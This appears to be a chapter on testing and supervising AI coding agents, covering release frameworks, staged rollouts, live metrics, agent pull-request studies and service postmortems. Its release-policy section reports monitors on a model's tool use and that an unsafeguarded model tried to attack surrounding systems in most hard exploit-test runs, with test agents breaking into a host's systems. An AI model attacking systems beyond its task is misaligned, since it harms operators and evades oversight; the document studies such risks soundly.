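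The proofs for the 123 libraries are narrow. A library that never crashes can still return the wrong answer. The proofs also cover only single-threaded test programs compiled for RISC-V processors, while most companies' servers use other processors and do many things at once.

For the login bug, a company could prove that its password routine refuses every empty or missing password. The proof would be valid even if the mobile app used a different routine that let everyone in, so a developer would still have to check that the specification covers every way to log in. That should be much easier than finding the flaw in several hundred lines of code. If CI rechecks the proof after each change, an agent can't later break the property undetected.

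### How AI developers decide on releases

AI developers also use test results to decide what they may release and how closely to watch it. OpenAI's framework covers *severe harm*, which the company defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks three abilities that could lead to such harm: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and improving AI itself. A model reaches the *High* threshold if it significantly increases an existing danger, and OpenAI must then have sufficient safeguards before releasing it. At the *Critical* threshold, where a model could create a new kind of danger, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development.

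Automated tests come first. Each has an "indicative" threshold, a score OpenAI chose in advance as a sign that the model may be dangerous. An internal Safety Advisory Group weighs the scores with other evidence and can ask for more thorough tests, such as experts trying to misuse the model. The group then makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, which decides. The framework also covers agents OpenAI uses only internally, if they are substantially more capable than earlier ones.

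GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the answers had leaked into the training data, so it built another test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Experts also had Astra attack a hardened browser and operating system, where it found unknown flaws and combined them into working attacks.

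OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards. It had also paused some training for two weeks after agents in a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the new rules for internal use. Monitors check Astra whenever it uses tools. If they flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models.

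In tests, Astra was also much less likely than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to overstep its instructions. On the hardest ExploitGym tasks, Sol without its production safeguards tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI's announcement doesn't include the number of runs. Even zero attempts in 300 runs would be consistent with a true rate of 1%, which is a good reason to keep the monitors. OpenAI released Astra on September 3, 2026, and at first limited its most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026).

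Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies more on written arguments. It describes dangerous abilities, such as helping people with basic scientific training to make biological weapons, but doesn't specify the tests that would show a model has them. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a report on the risks of its models and whether the models' benefits justify those risks. The report must cover released models and any internal ones that could pose significantly greater risks from misbehaviour or automated research. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the report's assessment is adequate and what the company may do next.

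The August 2026 report makes its case in numbered claims, much like the five premises above. One claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The report also lists pull request reviews among the measures that can block harmful actions in internal use, so code review at Anthropic is partly a safeguard against its own models.

#### High scores with opposite consequences

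A high score on ordinary coding tasks is a reason to supervise an agent less, so the more serious error is to overestimate the agent, which may lead the company to merge bad code. The opposite error is more serious in tests of dangerous abilities, where a high score is a reason for more safeguards. If a cybersecurity test underestimates a model, the developer may release it with too little protection.

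The two kinds of test also need different conditions. To estimate what an attacker could achieve, OpenAI gives a model the best available tools and settings, uses a version that rarely refuses, and treats the result as a lower bound. A company deciding whether to let its agent merge login fixes should test the ordinary production version and use the low end of the estimated success rate. Some of OpenAI's published results for Astra come from a special access programme, not the default product. OpenAI warns that the default safeguards can interrupt legitimate work, especially long tasks, so an agent may do worse in a company's pipeline than in a test without those safeguards.

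A new model may well score higher on tests of both fixing and exploiting flaws, since both involve finding them. A company that adopts such a model could sensibly review fewer of its bug fixes while giving it less access to the network.

### Fixed thresholds or case-by-case judgement

Setting thresholds in advance makes it harder to rationalise a failing score. If a team has spent six months preparing an agent that needs 90% and scores 88%, somebody will suggest that two of the failed tasks were unfair. They may be right, but they would probably not have looked so closely at the tasks the agent passed. Outsiders can also check whether a company kept to a written rule. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's policy set out the protections required at each level of ability, and committed Anthropic to pausing if it couldn't provide them in time.

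Anthropic has since given up much of that structure for practical reasons. In 2024 it stopped relying on prespecified tests because they could miss new risks or trigger warnings too early, and because its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance. Its three-month testing schedule had led teams to test often rather than thoroughly. It also found lists of required protections for future models too rigid. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench supports the concern about prespecified tests, since a threshold on that test alone couldn't have shown whether the score came from real skill or leaked answers.

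Relying on judgement has its own problems. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in February that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, and that doing so required assessments that were more subjective than it would like. It revised its definition of the automated-research threshold in April and again in July. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online critique, finds it very unclear how much assurance OpenAI's framework requires for the safeguards against misuse. OpenAI said in the framework that it expected to update the document before any model reached the Critical threshold, but in August 2026, when Astra seemed likely to reach it, OpenAI was still describing an update as future work.

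Developers can also be stricter than the rules require. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November so that its safety measures could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the essay that announced the pause, presents the company's recent steps as voluntary and proposes laws that would require risk assessments, testing and outside evaluators embedded in AI companies. Amodei has reason to want laws as well as voluntary steps, because a company can end a voluntary pause whenever it likes.

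A company with a coding agent is better placed to use fixed thresholds than a developer trying to prevent a catastrophe that has never happened. Its agent may make hundreds of changes a month, most failures do little damage, and the company can count them. Before testing, it can write down the highest acceptable $q$ for each change class, the minimum number of tasks, and the name of the person who decides. Anyone should be able to tighten supervision at once if something looks wrong. Loosening it below the written standard should follow the same procedure as overriding the CI gate, with approval from somebody who isn't responsible for the agent's success.

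To prevent disasters, the company should use conditions that someone can verify directly instead of a minimum score. For example, the company could require an engineer to confirm two things before the agent merges a database migration: that the migration account can't delete tables, and that the company has restored a backup within the past month. If either condition isn't met, the agent can't merge the migration, even if it has passed every task in the suite.

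## Checking the decision against live use

A company that lets an agent merge its own changes is relying on a prediction. In the earlier example, the agent was expected to get 95% of library updates right, and only about 1% of the updates that passed CI were expected to be bad. Both figures are based on test tasks, but the company can check them on real requests, starting where mistakes do no harm.

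### Widening the agent's remit in stages

Suppose the company makes about 200 library updates a month. It begins with a *trial run*, in which the agent attempts 60 updates that developers are making anyway. The company uses the developers' versions and only compares the agent's with them. If the agent's success rate is 95%, it should get about three wrong, and there is only a 1% chance that it will get eight or more wrong. If it does, the company should find out how its real requests differ from its test tasks.

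If the trial run goes well, the agent gets a small share of the work, and its remit widens later:

| Stage | What the agent does | Condition for moving on | Limit for going back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial run | Attempts 60 updates that nobody uses | At most 7 wrong | None |
| Small share | Makes a quarter of the updates, and a developer reviews each one | At most 2 bad updates found in 100 that pass CI | 3 bad updates found |
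| Automatic merging | Merges minor updates, and developers check a random tenth | Three months within the limits | 2 bad updates in a month's sample, or any incident |
| Wider remit | Merges major updates too | None | The same limits |

The company should pick the quarter at random. If developers chose, they would probably hand over the easy updates.

The limit of three bad updates comes from the earlier rule for when review is worth its cost. With a catch rate of 0.7, a review cost of $60 and a loss of $2,000 per bad update, that happens when more than $60/(0.7\times 2{,}000) = 4.3\%$ of the updates that pass CI are bad. At that rate, reviewers would find an average of three bad updates in every 100. An agent with the predicted 1% rate of bad updates would reach the limit 3% of the time, compared with 58% for an agent at 4.3% and 97% for an agent at 10%. So the limit stops an agent that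 is much worse than predicted but often misses one that is only somewhat worse.

When the agent crosses a limit, anyone on the team can immediately send it back to the previous stage. It advances again after the company has found the cause and the agent has met the condition a second time.

### Five live measures

The *acceptance rate* is the share of an agent's finished changes that people merge. It depends partly on how carefully they review the changes. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a software company that had set out to double its merged pull requests per engineer. Between January 2024 and April 2026, the share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%, but the merge rate hardly changed.

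Merged changes may also not work as claimed. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reran 30 merged speed improvements by agents. Eighteen delivered the claimed improvement, three delivered less, and nine brought no significant gain or made the program slower. Fourteen of the 30 changed the program's behaviour on inputs that the tests didn't cover. The acceptance rate rose with the agent's record in the repository, from about a third to 70%. Trust in agents with good records may be partly deserved, but it could also let weak changes through.

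A rejection doesn't always mean the agent did badly. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe, 2026) examined ten rejected upgrades that developers had submitted under their own names with an agent's help. Automated cleanup had closed four of them as stale, and newer updates had replaced three.

The *revert rate* is the share of merged changes that somebody later undoes. It takes weeks to appear, and it can look too low when the number of merges is growing. If a company merges 1,000 changes in March and 1,100 in April, and developers revert 20 of the March changes in April, dividing April's reverts by April's merges gives 1.8% instead of 2%. Counting reverts by the month of the original merge avoids this. The revert rate also misses some problems because developers fix them in a later change, and it includes some sound code that developers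 revert because they have redesigned the feature.

*Later defects* are bugs that people trace back to a change, which is hard to do reliably. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) looked for fixes that touched the same files within 30 days of an agent's merge. They found a possible fix for 22.9% of 4,505 merges, but only 4.5% remained after they checked whether the fix corrected the agent's change. Within the same repositories, the odds of a confirmed fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' merges as for people's (95% interval 1.10 to 2.39). Half of the fixes came in the first week.

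*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) uses a different method and finds evidence for the opposite conclusion. It starts from bug fixes made by people and checks who made the previous commit to the same file. Claude Code had made that commit only a third as often as its share of all commits would predict. However, the previous commit may not have caused the bug.

How soon people modify an agent's code doesn't conclusively show whether deploying the agent was the right decision. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) analysed the same code in many ways. When they treated every line as independent, they found in 15 of 22 comparisons across repositories that people modified code from the agent Devin sooner than human code. When they allowed for lines in the same repository changing together, they found this in only three of the 22.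 Unmodified code may also contain undiscovered bugs.

*Human editing time* is the time people spend reviewing and correcting the agent's work. It matters for cost, but it is hard to record when a developer switches between several agents. The time between opening and merging a pull request is easier to measure, but it includes nights and other idle time. Low editing time and high acceptance can both come from careless review.

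*Incidents* are failures that harm the live service or its users, such as outages and leaked data. They are closest to what the company wants to prevent, but people often disagree about the cause. Incidents are also rare, so a month without one is weak evidence of safety. The random checks in the table can catch problems that customers haven't noticed, but a sample of 20 updates a month is too small to reveal a slow decline.

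### Agents' pull requests compared with people's

Microsoft has published results from ten months of using GitHub's Copilot coding agent on dotnet/runtime, the code at the core of its .NET software. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) compares closed pull requests by agents and people. Barrak and colleagues separate agents whose involvement is disclosed on the pull request from "silent" ones, whose involvement shows only in the commits:

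| Source | Agents' pull requests | Merged, agents | Merged, people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, dotnet/runtime | 878 | 67.9% | 87.1% for Microsoft staff, 79.7% for others |
| *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* | 31,268 | 76.8% | 82.8% |
| Barrak and colleagues, silent agents | 27,842 | 87.4% | 78.9% |
| Barrak and colleagues, disclosed agents | 10,779 | 76.3% | 78.9% |

Microsoft's rates leave out pull requests that were still open.

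The silent agents' lead comes from where developers use them. Repositories with silent-agent pull requests merge more of everyone's work. They merge 86.2% of people's pull requests, compared with 75.6% elsewhere. Within the same repositories, after adjusting for size, tool and month, the merge rate was 4.0 percentage points lower for silent agents' pull requests than for human ones, and 10.4 points lower for disclosed agents' pull requests. Differences in the type of change didn't explain the gap.

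The choice of requests can also bias a comparison within one repository. At Microsoft, maintainers mostly give the agent well-defined tasks and keep work that needs more judgement for themselves. This should make the agent look better than it would on a random mix of tasks. The agent's success rate was 84.7% for removing old code, 69.4% for bug fixes and 54.5% for performance work, so its overall rate depends on how many of each it is given.

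After Microsoft gave the agent build instructions and access to the packages it needed, the share of its finished pull requests that maintainers merged rose from 38.1% to 69%. The first figure comes from at most 24 pull requests, and the models improved over the following months. But the rate had already reached 69% in June 2025, a month after the first setup changes, so the setup probably explains much of the rise.

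Revert rates are even harder to compare between studies. Microsoft found that developers had reverted 3 of the agent's 535 merged pull requests (0.6%) and 33 of 4,251 others (0.8%), too few to show a difference. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) reports much higher rates within 90 days of merging: 6.1% for OpenAI's Codex, 14.5% for Devin and 11.5% for people. Microsoft searched for pull requests that named the one they reversed. Kraishan searched the later history of each pull request's most-changed file for commits with revert-style messages, which may include reverts of someone else's work. Kraishan's data end in July 2025, so they don't describe current agents. Users also chose which agent got which job.

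A company can avoid much of this bias by setting aside requests that either an agent or a developer could handle and assigning them at random.

### METR's trials of developer speed

METR tested whether AI tools make developers faster. In its first trial, from February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to speed them up.

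The follow-up began in August 2025 and included 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who had returned from the first trial, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. Tasks took 4% less time with AI for the 47 new developers, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero change in time.

METR considers these results unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30 to 50% of those surveyed had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One participant avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand. Another finished none of the tasks for which METR had forbidden AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and developers who ran several agents at once struggled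 to record their time.

AI would probably have helped most with the missing developers and tasks, so METR thinks the true speedup is likely larger than its estimates. The first result is therefore a poor guide to current tools, but the second doesn't establish how much has changed. A company that runs its own trial should randomise requests after they arrive, so that developers can't withhold the ones they would rather give to an agent.

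Time saved also differs from value created, because people may use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped, such as building an interactive dashboard for their data. For this reason, METR asked 349 technical workers in a survey how much more value they created with AI.

### Two declines that users noticed first

In August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the decline to three bugs in the systems that run the models. Starting on August 5, the first bug sent some requests to the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests until August 29, when a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic made it worse. In the worst hour, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users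 had far more trouble than others.

Two more bugs appeared in late August. A faulty setting occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious syntax errors into code. A change to how Claude picks its next token exposed a compiler bug that sometimes dropped the most probable token. A workaround had hidden that bug since December 2024, but engineers removed the workaround because they thought they had fixed the cause.

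Anthropic normally runs benchmarks and spot checks, and releases changes to a small group first. These precautions missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still completes the task. Anthropic also says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. If the first bug had affected 0.8% of trials and all of them had failed, the score would have dropped by 0.8 points. Given the run-to-run variation measured on SWE-bench Verified, detecting that drop would take about 56 runs of a 500-task suite on each version.

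Growing complaints led Anthropic to investigate in late August. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations, and the bugs produced different symptoms on different platforms. Anthropic fixed or rolled back the faults in September. It then developed more sensitive evaluations, added tests for unexpected characters and decided to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems, where they can catch faults in how requests reach the servers.

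The next decline came from the agent harness. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes from spring 2026:

| Change to Claude Code | In use | Why testing didn't stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Tests showed slightly worse results, which Anthropic accepted in return for speed |
| Old reasoning deleted after an hour without activity | March 26 to April 10 | A bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle |
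| Instruction to keep messages short | April 16 to April 20 | The first set of evaluations showed no loss |

The evaluations had detected the effect of the first change, but Anthropic misjudged how much users would mind. It offered a setting to raise the effort again, but most users kept the default.

The second change was meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to an idle session, but the harness deleted it again at every later turn. Claude kept working without the reasoning behind its earlier edits. The bug passed human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and internal use. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce inside the company, and engineers needed more than a week to find the cause. When Anthropic later had Claude review the faulty pull requests, Opus 4.7 found the bug when given all the relevant repositories, but Opus 4.6 didn't.

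The third change was a prompt instruction that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100, unless a task needed more detail. It passed several weeks of internal testing. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the engineers withdrew the instruction immediately.

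The three changes affected different users at different times, so the complaints looked like ordinary variation at first. By late April, Fortune (2026) was reporting that some heavy users had cancelled their subscriptions. Anthropic says that users who sent specific, reproducible examples helped it find the problems. It now plans to have more of its staff use the public version and to test every system prompt change on each model. Changes that might make Claude less capable will get a longer trial period, broader evaluations and a gradual release.

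More trials of the same tasks might have exposed the prompt's effect, but they wouldn't have revealed the memory bug unless a session had been idle for an hour. They also couldn't have shown Anthropic how users would weigh speed against quality.

### Turning a live failure into a task

The memory bug would make a good regression task. A user first explains why the agent must keep an old function and asks for an edit. The evaluation harness then simulates an hour's pause and sends several follow-up requests, the last of which could lead the agent to remove the function. The agent passes if the function is still there and the requested edits work.

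To build such a task, the company needs the transcript, the code as it stood at the time, and the agent's exact versions and settings. It first reproduces the failure with those versions. A failure that occurs in one attempt out of 20 takes 59 independent trials to reproduce with 95% probability, so one clean rerun is weak evidence that the failure is gone. Next, someone writes a grader and confirms that it rejects the failed result and accepts a correct one. The repaired agent should then pass far more often than the old one. Changing a few details, such as the length of the pause, helps show whether the repair works beyond the original case.

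Complaints are a biased source of tasks. Anthropic notes that feedback is sparse, leans towards severe problems and rarely includes an explanation. It also recommends reading a sample of transcripts every week. The deploying company should keep mixing in ordinary requests, which it can take from the random checks.

### Changes that cancel an approval

An approval covers the agent, access and work that the company tested. Some changes should suspend it:

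| What changed | What the company does |
|---|---|
| The model | Restores human review, runs the full suite and repeats the trial run |
| The harness, including prompts, tools and default effort | Restores human review until the full suite passes |
| Permissions, such as new passwords or network access | Withdraws the new access until it has tested what the agent does with it |
| The work, such as another language or vaguer requests | Starts the new kind of work with a trial run |
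| The remaining checks, such as fewer reviewers or weaker tests | Restores human review until it has measured the new catch rate |

The last row is easy to overlook because the agent hasn't changed. At the company He and colleagues studied, human review shrank while the merge rate stayed flat. An approval that assumed the old level of review would have become outdated, and the merge rate would not have shown this.

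Testing every harness release separately would be impractical, so the company can stay on one version and test a batch of updates once a month. If a security fix can't wait, the company can install it immediately and have people review the agent's changes until the suite has run.

The company can't control changes on the vendor's servers, such as the routing bug of 2025, so it has to rely on the nightly tests and live limits to catch them. Approvals should also expire after a set period, perhaps six months, because requests can change gradually without triggering a new test.
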